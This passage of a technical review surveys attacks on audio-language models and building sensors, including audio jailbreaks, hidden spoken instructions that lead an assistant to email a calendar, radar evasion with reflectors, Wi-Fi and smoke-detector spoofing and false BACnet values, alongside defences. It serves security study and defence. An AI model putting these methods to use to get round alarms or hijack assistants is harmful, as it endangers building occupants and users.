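Other attacks are meant to make a model produce forbidden content. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 70 percent success when the attacker plays a sound through the air after the user has finished speaking, without knowing the request in advance. Sounds computed on other models succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio 13 to 34 percent of the time. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes altered recordings that listeners still recognise as a harmless message but that lead the model to give a harmful answer. Neither result shows that an attacker could open a door this way.

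### Break-ins that a detector misses or invents

A sound-event detector identifies sounds such as breaking glass, alarms or gunshots. It divides the audio into short frames and estimates which types of event are present in each one, so it can report speech and an alarm at the same time.

To hide or invent an event convincingly, an attacker has to leave the detector's other reports alone. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, therefore minimised

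ℓ_target + α · ℓ_rest

where ℓ_target measures how far the detector's output is from the false report, ℓ_rest measures unwanted changes elsewhere, and α sets the balance. They inserted or deleted three-second events in 1,000 recordings. The attack changed 82 percent of the intended frames on an older detector, CRNN, and 92 percent on a newer one, ATST-SED. It also altered 5.2 and 0.7 percent of the other frames.

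The percentages are shares of frames, not of break-ins missed. If an attack erases 92 percent of a three-second event, about a quarter of a second remains, and some alarms would respond to that. The team had full knowledge of both detectors and added the changes digitally. A burglar would have to play the right sound at the right moment and allow for the room's echoes, and the experiments did not test either.

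Replaying a recording needs no such calculation. A recording of breaking glass contains most of what the detector has learned to recognise, so a detector that relies only on the type of sound cannot easily distinguish it from the real event. A poor loudspeaker may lose the sharp initial crack, but a good one will reproduce more of it. The San Jose figures for false gunshot alerts come from ordinary use and do not measure deliberate replay.

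Loud noise can hide a real event by reducing the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_event / P_noise)

If the sound of breaking glass reaches the microphone with 100 times the power of the ventilation noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels. If a cleaning machine then adds noise with 100 times the power of the ventilation, the ratio falls to about 0 decibels. Su and colleagues did not measure how many events background noise masks, but they tested added random noise as a possible defence. The share of unintended changes on CRNN rose from 5.2 to 9.3 percent, so noise can also cause errors. An operator can test the detector during the noisiest normal hour and have the system report a fault when the background stays unusually loud.

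A voice in a recording that falsely mentions a sound can also make an audio-language model report that sound, according to *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026). When the false claim concerned a plausible sound, Audio Flamingo 3 accepted it 16 percent of the time if it came as text and 67 percent of the time if a voice in the recording made it. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rates were 28 and 95 percent. A guard should therefore listen to the original recording before acting on a model's description of a gunshot.

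### Removing the hidden change

Compression, resampling and smoothing can remove fragile changes to a sound before it reaches the model. Resampling at a lower rate cut the success rate of Su and colleagues' attack from 92 to 51 percent on ATST-SED, but only from 82 to 72 percent on CRNN. Detectors that compared the model's output before and after such processing did little better than chance at catching Chen and colleagues' echo-like changes. An attack designed to work when played in a room may also withstand mild processing.

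Training can help more. Nafez and colleagues reduced the word error rate under attack from 92.6 to 27.8 percent by training the private recognisers on changes computed from the public model. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, can train a copy in the same way and use it to compute changes. An earlier version of the defence gave only limited protection against such an attacker, so the team added training on changes computed from both the public and private models. This substantially improved resistance to the adaptive attack but somewhat reduced resistance to the original one.

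A physical barrier acts on sound before any software processes it. Ning and colleagues designed a microphone cover that stopped five audible attacks in every test they ran within the attacks' published ranges. However, an attacker could account for the cover's effect when searching for a sound that works, as others have done for a room's effect, so those tests may overstate the cover's protection.

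### Comparing transcripts, voices and directions

Another defence sends the sound to several recognisers and raises an alert if their transcripts differ. One example, listed by Ning and colleagues, is MVP-EARS, which also needs the raw audio that many speakers do not provide. The recognisers should have different origins, because two models with a shared audio encoder can make the same mistake, as the partial success against Voxtral-Small shows. Comparing transcripts does not help against a clear spoken instruction in a foreign language, since every recogniser may transcribe it correctly.

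Liu and colleagues separate overlapping sounds into two tracks, check whether the voices differ, and block the input if the quieter track contains meaningful words.

| Disguise | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Speeded-up speech | 42% | 20% |
| Noise-like texture | 49% | 6% |

The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5 percent of harmless requests in traffic, on a bus or in a park. With cafeteria noise it blocked 14 percent, and with the sound of an office meeting 35 percent. Liu and colleagues expect it to work less well if the attacker replays or clones the user's voice, but they did not test this.

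A device with several microphones can estimate where a sound came from. Sound from an angle θ reaches two microphones a distance d apart with a time difference of

Δt = d sin θ / v

where v is the speed of sound. A room system could ignore commands from a ceiling loudspeaker or a television if it knows their direction. Echoes blur the estimate, and an attacker near the user would pass the check. The good results of EarArray, the multi-microphone detector, concern ultrasound, so they say little about audible speech.

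### Checking the model and confirming the action

Warning the audio-language model Voxtral-Mini about hidden instructions reduced the success rate of Chen and colleagues' attack by less than seven percentage points in most categories. Asking the model to check its own answer exposed only 28 percent of attacks. Another method, which measured how heavily the model's internal calculations weighted the recording relative to the user's request, detected 93 percent. When the team reduced the attack's effect on those calculations, detection fell to 69 percent, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. This detection method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service rarely have.

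Requiring the user to confirm an action limits the damage even when detection fails. In a two-step attack that read a calendar and emailed its contents, Voxtral-Mini often generated a confirmation request before sending the email. The attack succeeded 59 percent of the time on Voxtral-Mini, compared with 83 and 95 percent on two models that generated these requests less often or not at all. Ordinary software should enforce the confirmation step so that the model cannot skip it. A button on a screen is safer than a spoken "yes", which an attacker could also play.

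### Meeting assistants and voice-controlled rooms

The file-based results apply most directly to meeting assistants, because a remote participant's audio reaches them as data, without crossing the room. Chen and colleagues mention this scenario but did not test a meeting platform, where compression and noise removal might weaken the attack. The attack also succeeded less often in longer recordings. A 15-second altered segment worked 97 percent of the time in a one-minute recording and 58 percent in a ten-minute one, although a 30-second segment raised the ten-minute rate to 89 percent. These tests used one small model and did not cover an hour-long meeting.

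An assistant that only drafts minutes can still produce a false summary, so participants need access to the recording. One that can also send emails or download files can do the organisation more serious harm, and should wait for a participant to approve each action on a screen. The separation defence is poorly suited to this setting because it often blocked harmless requests amid meeting noise.

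The loudspeaker tests show that nearby speech poses a real risk to voice-controlled rooms, but they do not give a reliable success rate for a particular ceiling microphone or conference table. A false command to dim the lights is a nuisance, but commands that unlock a door, disable an alarm or start a machine should require a badge, a button or another check that sound alone cannot satisfy.

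## Occupancy, radar, smoke and climate sensors

On a winter afternoon, two people testing the heating in a university laboratory building could not open a stairwell door until they pulled together, and a gust of air then rushed past them into the building. One of them, a consulting engineer, described this in ES Magazine, a trade magazine for building-system designers. Without any tampering, an outdoor temperature sensor worth about 50 dollars had developed a fault, and its reading had gradually risen from a correct −8 °C to about 18 °C.

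The control program ran the preheating coils' hot-water pumps only when the outdoor temperature was below 10 °C, so it switched them off. Without the pumps, the coils could not warm the freezing air coming in, and protective thermostats correctly stopped all three supply units. The exhaust fans were not linked to the supply fans, so they kept running, and they sped up because so little air was reaching them. Indoor pressure fell so far that flammable pentane came up through the floor drains, according to a fire marshal who took readings. People evacuated the building.

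Every component except the sensor worked as programmed. The error spread because all three supply units relied on the same reading, and because 18 °C is a believable temperature, whereas a broken sensor wire often produces an absurd value that software can reject. An attacker who wanted to shut down the building would only need to cause the same believable error. The account is one engineer's undated recollection, but each step follows physically from the one before. The engineer recalls no lasting change except a new sensor, so the link between supply and exhaust may never have been added.

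### From a reading to a fan speed

A building management system is a network of controllers that compare readings with target values, called setpoints, and move valves, dampers and fans to close the gap. Ventilation shows how directly a reading can turn into an action. Suppose n people in a room each breathe out carbon dioxide at a rate G, and a fan replaces room air with outdoor air at a rate Q. To hold the concentration at the setpoint Cₛ when outdoor air contains Cₒ, the fan has to deliver

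Q = nG / (Cₛ − Cₒ)

A room with 20 people, each breathing out 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide per second, needs about 172 litres of outdoor air per second to stay at a setpoint of 1,000 parts per million when the outdoor concentration is 420. If the occupancy sensor reports only three people, the controller supplies 26 litres per second. The concentration then climbs towards 420 + (20/3) × 580, or about 4,300 parts per million, and the room becomes very stuffy. A system that counts people but does not measure carbon dioxide cannot detect the error.

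### Sensing people by heat and by Wi-Fi

Some buildings count people with cameras, but the device that switches on a corridor light is usually a passive infrared sensor. It responds to the same body heat as a thermal camera but forms no picture. Inside are typically two small elements that produce an electrical signal when their temperature changes. A faceted lens divides the room into strips and directs the radiation from each strip to one element or the other. In simplified form, the output is

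V ∝ d(Φ₁ − Φ₂)/dt

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the infrared power reaching the two elements. When the whole room warms up slowly, both change together and the difference stays near zero. Someone walking across the strips warms one element before the other, and the output swings up and down.

The sensor detects moving warmth, which is treated as a sign that the room is occupied. Someone reading quietly at a desk may produce no signal, so controllers usually keep the lights and ventilation on for some minutes after the last movement. A longer delay makes it less likely that the lights will go off while someone is still there, but it wastes more energy once the room is empty. A warm curtain moving above a radiator can also make an empty room register as occupied.

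Wi-Fi sensing, the technique behind the weapons detector that the Pennsylvania school switched off, can pick up much smaller movements. A receiver estimates for every packet how walls, furniture and people have altered the radio signal on its way. If H is this estimate, then

H = H_static + H_event

where H_static comes from the room and H_event from whatever is moving in it. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, added a third term with a metasurface, a panel that changes electronically how it reflects radio waves. They recorded the signal of a real event, then controlled the panel so that its reflections imitated that event in a room where it was not happening.

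In one setting, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings identified 58 percent of the imitations as the intended activity, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. The team also misled three published methods that rely on unencrypted feedback from Wi-Fi devices to measure breathing. Encrypting the feedback would deprive an attacker of useful information, but the 58 percent result did not depend on that information.

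Kortz and colleagues aim to reproduce the measurement that a real event would cause at the receiver. A better model can resist an adversarial pattern, but if this copy is close enough, even a perfect model will report the event, and no software that examines only that receiver's data can expose the attack. However, the attacker has to place a panel in the room and know where the Wi-Fi devices are, and the analysis assumes that nobody else is moving. Kortz and colleagues show how to make an empty room appear occupied, which could set off an alarm or run the ventilation all night, but not how to hide a person who is there.

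### The radar's moving threshold

Millimetre-wave radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long and works in darkness and fog. The usual type transmits a tone that rises steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted tone has moved on, and the gap between the two frequencies is

f = 2BR / (cτ)

where R is the distance to the object, c is the speed of light, and the tone rises by B over a time τ. Two objects show up separately if their distances differ by at least c/2B, which is 15 centimetres for a rise of 1 GHz. Small changes in the echo from one sweep to the next give the object's speed towards or away from the radar. The result is a grid with distance along one side and speed along the other, and each cell holds the strength of the echo at that combination.

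The radar then has to decide which cells contain an object. A fixed threshold would work badly, because a fan, rain or a metal shelf can raise the background in part of the grid. Most systems therefore set a separate threshold for every cell by looking at the cells around it. In the common version it is

T = N(P^(−1/N) − 1) · I

N is the number of reference cells, which are the neighbouring cells used, and I is their mean intensity. P is the false-alarm rate that the designer accepts for an empty cell. The reference cells exclude those touching the tested cell, because a strong echo spills into them.

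With N = 16 reference cells and P = 0.00001, the threshold is about 17 times the background. With a very large number of reference cells, it would be only 11.5 times. The higher threshold allows for the uncertainty in averaging over only 16 cells.

The radar easily detects a person whose echo is 100 times as strong as the background, because 100 is well above the threshold of 17. But if one reference cell contains an echo 200 times as strong as the background, the mean rises to (15 + 200)/16, or about 13.4, and the threshold rises to about 227. The person's echo is now below the threshold, so the radar reports nothing in the person's cell. This can happen by accident when two people walk close together.

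### mmVeil and the settings that defeat it

*Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* (Akinwale, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents mmVeil, an attack that produces this effect deliberately. An intruder carries reflectors that raise the radar's thresholds around him and also hide one another. The equipment cost less than 100 dollars, while earlier ways of hiding from such a radar needed radio equipment costing thousands. The attacker has to know where the radar is, how finely it separates distances and speeds, and how it calculates its threshold.

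The team counted a radar frame as a success only if it showed no moving object. In ten outdoor runs with a slow-moving robot, 44 percent of frames were successes, compared with none when the robot carried no reflectors. In a corridor the figure fell to 34 percent, probably because echoes from the walls and ceiling disturbed the effect. A person is harder to hide than the robot because the body reflects more strongly and its parts move at different speeds. The attack hid a walking volunteer in 15 percent of frames, and extra preparation raised this to 39 percent.

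The radar's configuration affected the attack's success rate more than the surroundings did. Across 15 combinations of distance and speed resolution, the rate ranged from zero to 46 percent. In two combinations, the team found no arrangement that worked. The rate exceeded 30 percent in only four, and even in those the attack weakened once the robot came within roughly three to six metres of the radar.

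Akinwale and colleagues call the attack highly effective under vulnerable configurations, but their measure is weak evidence of how a complete alarm would respond. The radar recorded 40 frames a second, and the robot took about 17 seconds to cover five metres. If the robot was hidden in 44 percent of frames, the radar still detected movement in about 370 others. An alarm that needs only a few detections would have gone off, but one that requires a long unbroken track might not have.

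The most practical defence they found was to base the threshold on the median of the reference cells instead of the mean. In the example above, one cell at 200 leaves the median of the 16 almost unchanged. Using the median nearly eliminated the attack, although an intruder who could affect more than half the cells would still defeat it. Another option is a learned model that examines the entire grid, where the disturbance around an intruder is obvious, but this needs more computing power and training data.

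They also recommend choosing a configuration that has resisted the attack in tests. They found no rule that predicts which configurations will resist it, so a buyer has to ask the supplier for test results or have the installed settings tested.

### Smoke detectors that watch a beam of light

The small optical smoke detector on an office ceiling usually has a dark chamber with a light source and a light sensor that do not face each other. Smoke that drifts in scatters some light onto the sensor, so more light means more smoke. Airports, auditoriums and other large halls often use beam detectors, which work the other way round. They send a beam across the hall, sometimes to a reflector and back, and raise the alarm when less of it arrives. The share of the light that gets through smoke of density k along a path of length L is

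r = e^(−kL)

Thin smoke with an extinction coefficient (k) of 0.01 per metre removes about 10 percent of the light over 10 metres and 39 percent over 50 metres. One beam can therefore replace a row of ceiling detectors, but its receiver faces an open hall.

*The System That Cried Wolf* (Shin, Noh and colleagues, 2020) describes tests at KAIST, a South Korean research university, on two commercial beam detectors from different manufacturers. Light directed at the detectors from a distance could make them raise a false alarm or miss simulated smoke. The manuals and data sheets of 16 products from eight suppliers described nearly the same working principle and no defence against such attacks. Other products of that period were therefore probably vulnerable too, though this is weaker evidence than a test of each one.

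Two of the proposed countermeasures are simple. One is a tube around the receiver that blocks light from everywhere except the direction of the reflector. The other is software that can check for readings smoke cannot cause. Smoke only weakens the detector's beam, so a signal stronger than in clean air must have another source, as must bright light while the beam is off. Shin and colleagues built a prototype with upper limits on the signal in both cases. It recognised simulated smoke from a humidifier and raised a separate security alarm during both kinds of attack.

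In many buildings, the fire-alarm system could not display that security alarm. On conventional fire-alarm wiring, a detector closes a circuit to report a fire and opens it to report a fault, and the control panel cannot identify the fault or which detector on the circuit has it. Only three of the 16 products supported the newer addressable wiring, on which each detector sends data under its own address. Even with addressable wiring, manufacturers follow no common standard, so one company's panel may not display a warning from another company's detector. Shin and colleagues argue that nobody can treat every fault as an emergency, and a report of tampering would look the same as a report of a dirty lens. A hall's operator can at least ask the supplier how a beam detector reports unexpected light and what staff will see on the panel.

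### Temperature and pressure

Most electronic thermometers in buildings contain a part whose electrical resistance changes with its own temperature. An outdoor sensor reads too high if it is in direct sun or above a warm exhaust vent, as a thermocouple does in front of a hairdryer.

Hospitals keep isolation rooms at slightly lower pressure than the corridor so that air, and any germs in it, flows inwards. Room-pressure sensors measure this difference, which is often only a few pascals, compared with about 100,000 for the atmosphere. In a common design, a thin membrane between the two sides bends towards the lower pressure, and a controller adjusts the fans to keep the bend constant. If the reading is false, air can flow outwards while the display shows that the room is safe. UC Irvine's *Hospital and laboratory biocontainment facilities vulnerable to terrorist attack* (2022) reports that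 sound can disturb these sensors, and that researchers found all eight models they tested, from five manufacturers, vulnerable to tampering.

### False values on the building's network

The engineer at the laboratory got the building running again by marking the outdoor reading as unreliable and entering a realistic temperature by hand. An intruder with access to the network could use such a function to inject a false temperature.

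Many building systems exchange readings and commands through BACnet, a protocol first standardised in 1995. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (Manzella and Hastings, 2026) reports that older versions neither encrypt messages nor check who sent them, so any device on the network can read and change values. It cites a count of about 31,000 BACnet devices in the United States that are reachable from the internet.

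A controller may accept a false value without acting on it. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (Verush, 2026) describes an authorised security exercise in Thun, Switzerland, in April 2026, in which a controller confirmed a change to a lighting command. The confirmation did not prove that the lamp had changed, because BACnet ranks competing commands by priority and a higher-priority command was already in force. Investigators reading a log of accepted changes therefore have to check which ones took effect. The priorities settle conflicts between programs, but they don't replace checks on who may send a command.

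Small changes to occupancy data can be hard to notice. *BIoTA Control-Aware Attack Analytics for Building Internet of Things* (2021) modelled an attacker who changes the reported location of 17 occupants from one zone of a building to another. The total stays correct, so a headcount at the entrance would not detect the change. Energy use in the modelled scenario rose from 79.69 to 82.23 kilowatt-hours, about 3 percent. In a second scenario, the attacker changed the reported location of 20 people to try to raise the carbon dioxide level in a laboratory by a quarter. Higher energy use is mostly a nuisance, but the same method can deprive a crowded room of fresh air.

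### Learned models that look for false readings

A learned occupancy model processes an injected value like any other input. If it estimates the number of people from carbon dioxide levels, a falsely low reading lowers the estimate. Researchers have therefore trained separate models to recognise readings that do not fit a building's normal behaviour.

Haque, Rahman and Shahriar, in *Ensemble-based Efficient Anomaly Detection for Smart Building Control Systems*, used a year of data from a commercial building in Pittsburgh. They calculated false readings that kept the total headcount constant and tested an autoencoder and a one-class support vector machine on them. The autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal readings, and it raises an alert when a rebuilt reading differs too much from the original. The support vector machine draws a boundary around normal readings and flags any that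 fall outside it.

The hardest test for detecting higher energy costs limited the attacker to moving one person between zones:

| Detector | False readings missed, of 3,666 | Normal readings flagged, of 3,666 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1,323 | 0 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0 | 190 |
| Both combined | 0 | 28 |

When the two detectors disagree, the combined detector uses whichever result is further from its own threshold. This worked well here because the two made opposite kinds of error. A rate of 28 false alarms in 3,666 would produce about 94 over the 12,357 readings in the full data set. The attacks were simulated on recorded data, and the attacker knew about the control system's consistency checks but did not adapt to these two detectors.

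Manzella and Hastings looked at network traffic instead. In July 2026 they published a test on a simulated network with a controller, an air-handling unit, two units that regulate airflow to separate zones, a chiller and an attacking computer. They trained five detectors on normal traffic only and tested them against six kinds of attack. They removed network addresses from the data so that a detector couldn't simply learn to flag the attacker's computer.

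Their main score, F1, combines precision, the share of flagged messages that were hostile, with recall, the share of hostile messages that the detector flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the best F1 of any detector, then the precision and recall of the one-class support vector machine, which had the best average.

| Attack | Best F1 | Precision | Recall |
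|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of read requests | 0.99 | 99% | 100% |
| Flood of discovery messages | 0.99 | 98% | 100% |
| Mapping the network | 0.96 | 93% | 99% |
| Changing critical settings | 0.88 | 68% | 93% |
| Sudden false reading | 0.77 | 65% | 95% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.73 | 56% | 87% |

Detection scores were lowest for the attacks that matter most for sensor spoofing. A flood stands out by the number of messages per second, but a replayed temperature arrives in an ordinary message with an ordinary value. The detector flagged 87 percent of the hostile messages in the replay test, but 44 percent of the messages it flagged were harmless. That share would probably be larger in a working building, where almost all traffic is harmless. The score for sudden false readings may also be too favourable, because Manzella and Hastings used that attack to choose the detectors' settings.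 No single model suited every case. The isolation forest, which was the best detector for replayed readings, missed more than 99 percent of the messages in both floods.

Physical knowledge of the building can reduce false alarms, though not necessarily misses. In *Defending against cyber-attacks in building HVAC systems through energy performance evaluation*, Chen, Sun and Qiao (2025) combined a model of how the building uses energy with a statistical model, and tested the method in simulation and in a real building. For attacks on sensors, they report a correct alarm rate of 94.4 percent but a true positive rate of 48.2 percent, so the method missed more than half of what it should have detected. The true positive rate for false control signals was higher, at 78.9 percent.

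A drifting sensor and a falsified one can produce the same readings, so even after a correct alert, staff must work out whether they need a technician or a security team. *Emulation and detection of physical faults and cyber-attacks on building energy systems*, published in 2024, connected real controllers to a simulated building and combined a network monitor with a fault detector. The combination distinguished specific attacks from equipment faults with an average accuracy of 90.2 percent. But the attacks the paper names are forced restarts and network floods, which leave clear traces in network traffic, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method would identify a false temperature reading that leaves little trace.

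Some tests do not distinguish faults from attacks. *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection* (2025) relabelled recordings of equipment faults, such as dirty coils and stuck dampers, as attacks. A detector that recognises these faults is useful for maintenance, and it would presumably have helped at the laboratory, but faults are not disguised to look normal, as an attack may be. A buyer should ask what a supplier counted as attacks before relying on its detection rate.

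### What an authenticated protocol fixes

BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC) addresses the protocol's oldest weaknesses. BACnet International's *BACnet Security* (2020) describes it as a way to create secure connections between building devices. Each device holds a digital certificate, a file that lets others verify its identity, and the devices encrypt their messages. This prevents an intruder who plugs a laptop into the network from posing as the outdoor temperature sensor or altering its messages in transit.

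It is unclear how many buildings use BACnet/SC. Manzella and Hastings write that owners rarely deploy such features, but the paper they cite is from 2015, before BACnet/SC became part of the standard.

Older equipment can weaken the protection that BACnet/SC provides. *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026) explains that owners can introduce the protocol gradually and connect older BACnet networks through routers. This makes the change affordable, but the router's certificate identifies only the router. If someone injects a false value on the older network, the router can pass it on over a secure connection. Owners also still have to decide what each certified device may change, since a lighting controller, for example, should not be able to set the outdoor temperature reading.

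Flaws in devices can defeat the protocol's protections. Marek, Oberli and colleagues (2025), in *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation*, built a test rig in Switzerland with 27 BACnet devices in six separate installations, one of which used BACnet/SC. Security specialists who attacked it in February 2025 found passwords and cryptographic keys written permanently into the software, along with devices that malformed messages could crash. If every unit has the same unchangeable key, a buyer who extracts it from one unit defeats its protection in all of them. The paper does not name the affected products because some were still vulnerable, so it is unclear whether the BACnet/SC installation was among them.

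Authentication would not have helped at the laboratory either, because the faulty sensor was genuine. A link that slowed the exhaust fans whenever the supply fans stopped would have limited the damage, whether the false reading came from a fault, a hairdryer or an intruder on the network.

Secure protocols also create work that building staff may not expect, such as renewing certificates, updating device software and removing equipment from the network once it has left the building. Marek and colleagues observe that IT departments rarely take part when contractors set up building automation, and usually join only later to provide some resources. An owner who buys BACnet/SC therefore needs to decide before installation who will maintain the certificates. A sensor whose certificate has expired may drop off the network, leaving the ventilation program to run without its reading.

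## Checking one physical measurement against another

A second thermometer on another wall, or even a weather forecast, would have exposed the laboratory's false outdoor reading of 18 °C. Such physical cross-checks test a reading against an independent measurement or against what must accompany it under the laws of physics. Buildings can use five main kinds, each with a different weakness.

| Check | What it compares | What it catches | What it misses |
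|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor of another type | Two measurements of the same event | Attacks that work on only one of them | Attacks and faults that affect both |
| Physical model | A reading and its predicted value | Readings that don't fit the room or machine | Small errors, and large ones at first |
| Dummy sensor | A sensor and a copy that cannot sense the room | Interference in the circuit | Anything false in the scene |
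| Random change | The response and a secret pattern | Signals that don't follow the pattern | Reflections, which follow it automatically |
| Human confirmation | An alert and what a person sees or hears | Mistakes that are obvious to people | Events that caused no alert, falsified video |

### A second sensor of another type

A patterned shirt that hides its wearer from a camera doesn't change the echo a radar receives. An attacker who faces both has to carry out two different attacks at the same time. Two sensors of the same type can sometimes be checked against each other too. Xiao and colleagues note that different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may not disturb the other. These comparisons only work if at least some of the sensors still give accurate readings.

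Reading the same sensor twice is a much weaker check. *Checking is Believing* (2018), which deals with falsified events in computer-controlled physical systems, lists it as one option, along with comparing nearby devices and using a physical model. A second reading can reveal that malicious software altered the first one inside the program, but it can't reveal that someone is heating the sensor with a hairdryer, because the sensor will measure the same warm air again.

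*Haunted house* (2022) describes a test of cross-checks in an office that researchers had equipped with 48 sensors. Over two weeks, their system learned the sensor readings that accompany 22 types of event, then compared each reported event with the readings. For 15 types, it caught more than 99.9 percent of invented events without a false alarm. It caught most hidden events without false alarms for only 11 types. An invented event comes with a report, so the system can check the readings for that moment. A hidden event has no report, so the system has to check the readings continuously, which creates more chances for a false alarm.

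An attacker can also wait until something else in the room produces the right readings. In the office experiment, this worked for only a few types of event and involved long waits. But when Ozmen, Song and colleagues assumed an attacker with unlimited patience in *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification*, they found ways round 71 percent of two checking systems' descriptions of events. They examined the systems in a studio apartment and a patient room, with 12 controlled devices and 16 sensors in all.

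Most of these weaknesses come from overlapping physical effects. A television produces light as well as sound, so a system that confirms a lamp is on by looking only for extra light will accept a false report about the lamp when the television comes on. Opposite effects can hide an event. If an oven warms a room while the air conditioner cools it, the thermometer shows little change. Rule-based systems also often raise no alarm about a hidden event when only some of its expected readings appear, because alerting on partial evidence would cause more false alarms.

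Adding descriptions of combined events stopped 64 percent of the evasions against one system and 40 percent against the other. Ozmen and colleagues stopped the rest by moving two sensors in each room so that each event affected a different set of readings. In an office, this would mean placing a light sensor where it responds to the ceiling lights but not to the projector. Moving sensors takes little work, but the experiment assumed that the attacker could falsify reports of events and not sensor readings.

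### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A mathematical model of the room or machine can take the place of a second sensor. If y is the reading at time t and ŷ is the value the model predicts, their difference is the residual:

r(t) = |y(t) − ŷ(t)|

The system raises an alarm when r(t) stays above a threshold τ for a set time. The wait filters out brief disturbances, such as someone breathing on a carbon dioxide sensor. A higher threshold or a longer wait reduces false alarms but lets larger or longer manipulations go undetected.

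Controlled equipment is often easy to predict because its next state depends largely on its last command. If a heating valve has been fully open for half an hour and the reported temperature hasn't risen, either the valve or the heating has failed, or the reading is wrong. Xiao and colleagues describe research that applies the same principle to robotic vehicles by comparing their sensor readings with the movement their commands should have produced.

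The prediction must not depend on the reading it is used to check. The laboratory's outdoor temperature reading rose gradually, so a model that predicted each value to be close to the previous one would not have flagged any step from −8 °C to 18 °C. Comparing the readings with a forecast for the same town would have given a residual of up to 26 degrees.

### A meeting room that reports two people

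Suppose that a camera-based occupancy model reports two people in a meeting room that actually contains 12. The room holds 200 cubic metres of air, and the ventilation supplies 100 litres of outdoor air per second. As before, each person exhales 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide per second, and the outdoor concentration is 420 parts per million. If the room starts with outdoor air and n people enter together, the concentration after time t is

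C(t) = Cₒ + (nG/Q)(1 − e^(−Qt/V))

where V is the room's volume and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the ventilation formula. Each person eventually adds 50 parts per million. The air responds slowly, with a time constant V/Q of about 33 minutes, after which the concentration has covered 63 percent of the distance to its final value.

After 20 minutes, the building has four accounts of the room:

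| Source | Reading | People implied |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model | 2 people | 2 |
| Door counter | 13 in, 1 out | 12 |
| Carbon dioxide | 690 parts per million, still rising | about 12 |
| Cooling system | 1,000 watts more heat than from the empty room | about 9 |

Two people would have raised the carbon dioxide only to about 465 parts per million. The heat figure is based on the assumption that a projector produces 300 of the 1,000 watts and each person about 75. It is low because the walls and furniture are still absorbing some of the heat.

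The three sources also differ in how quickly they respond and how they go wrong. The door counter responds at once, but its errors add up. If it miscounts one crossing in 50, it makes about four errors in 200 crossings, so it needs a reset when the room is known to be empty. Heat is the least specific evidence, since that projector alone gives off as much as four people, and sunlight through a window can add more.

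Carbon dioxide is harder to explain away but takes time. If the threshold is 150 parts per million and the residual has to stay above it for five minutes, the delay depends on how many people the camera model has missed:

| People missed | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 36 minutes |
| 4 | 51 minutes |
| 3 or fewer | never |

The controller can respond sooner by using the rate at which the concentration is rising. Rearranging the balance of carbon dioxide in the room gives an estimate of the number of people:

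n = [Q(C − Cₒ) + V · dC/dt] / G

This formula has no built-in lag, but it magnifies sensor errors. If two readings a minute apart differ by 10 parts per million through noise alone, the estimate changes by almost seven people. If the readings are ten minutes apart, the same error changes it by less than one person, but averaging over that time brings back some of the lag. If an open window doubles the supply of outdoor air, the estimate for the 12 people will eventually fall to six.

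An attacker who knows the threshold can hide three people indefinitely, but this does little harm to ventilation because the residual test limits the error to 150 parts per million, which makes the air only slightly stale and doesn't warrant an alarm. Carbon dioxide rises too slowly to alert a guard to a single burglar in time. In a closed office of 40 cubic metres with the ventilation off, one person raises the concentration by 7.5 parts per million per minute and takes 20 minutes to reach the threshold. The measurements are still useful for correcting a fan's airflow or helping an investigator work out afterwards what happened during the night.

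Small errors are more dangerous where they accumulate. Xiao and colleagues warn about sensors that measure a rate of change, such as a gyroscope, which measures how fast something turns. If a robot's gyroscope is wrong by half a degree per second, the robot's estimate of its direction is off by 30 degrees after a minute. A running total of the residuals can catch this kind of attack:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + r(t) − b)

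The allowance b covers the model's normal error. Even errors slightly above b add up in S over successive readings, and the system raises an alarm when S passes a limit. An attacker can still avoid detection by keeping the error below b, and a badly calibrated model will slowly push S past the limit and cause a false alarm.

These calculations assume a well-understood room. In energy-model tests by Chen, Sun and Qiao, a similar method missed more than half of the sensor attacks, so an operator needs measurements from the actual building before relying on such a method.

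### Dummy sensors and dark pixels

A disagreement between two ordinary sensors shows that one is wrong but may not show which. A dummy sensor avoids this problem for radio interference because it responds to nothing else, so any unusual signal from it must be interference.

Tu, Tida and colleagues, in *Transduction Shield*, first showed why a control system needs such a warning. They used radio interference from 30 centimetres away to lower a tyre pump's pressure reading. The controller worked correctly throughout, but because the reading was too low, it kept adding air until the real pressure was 36 pounds per square inch, when it should have stopped at 29.5.

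Their defence subtracts the dummy's signal from the sensor's. If s is the true signal and m is the interference, the two circuits ideally produce

sensor = s + m

dummy = b + m

where b is the dummy's normal output. Subtracting the dummy's change, m, from the sensor's output leaves s. In a test on another pressure sensor, this reduced the largest error from 10.39 volts to 1.07, or by about 90 percent. On a microphone, the system detected every period of injected noise or speech. It also recovered enough of the real sound for Google's voice assistant to recognise a command that the interference had drowned out.

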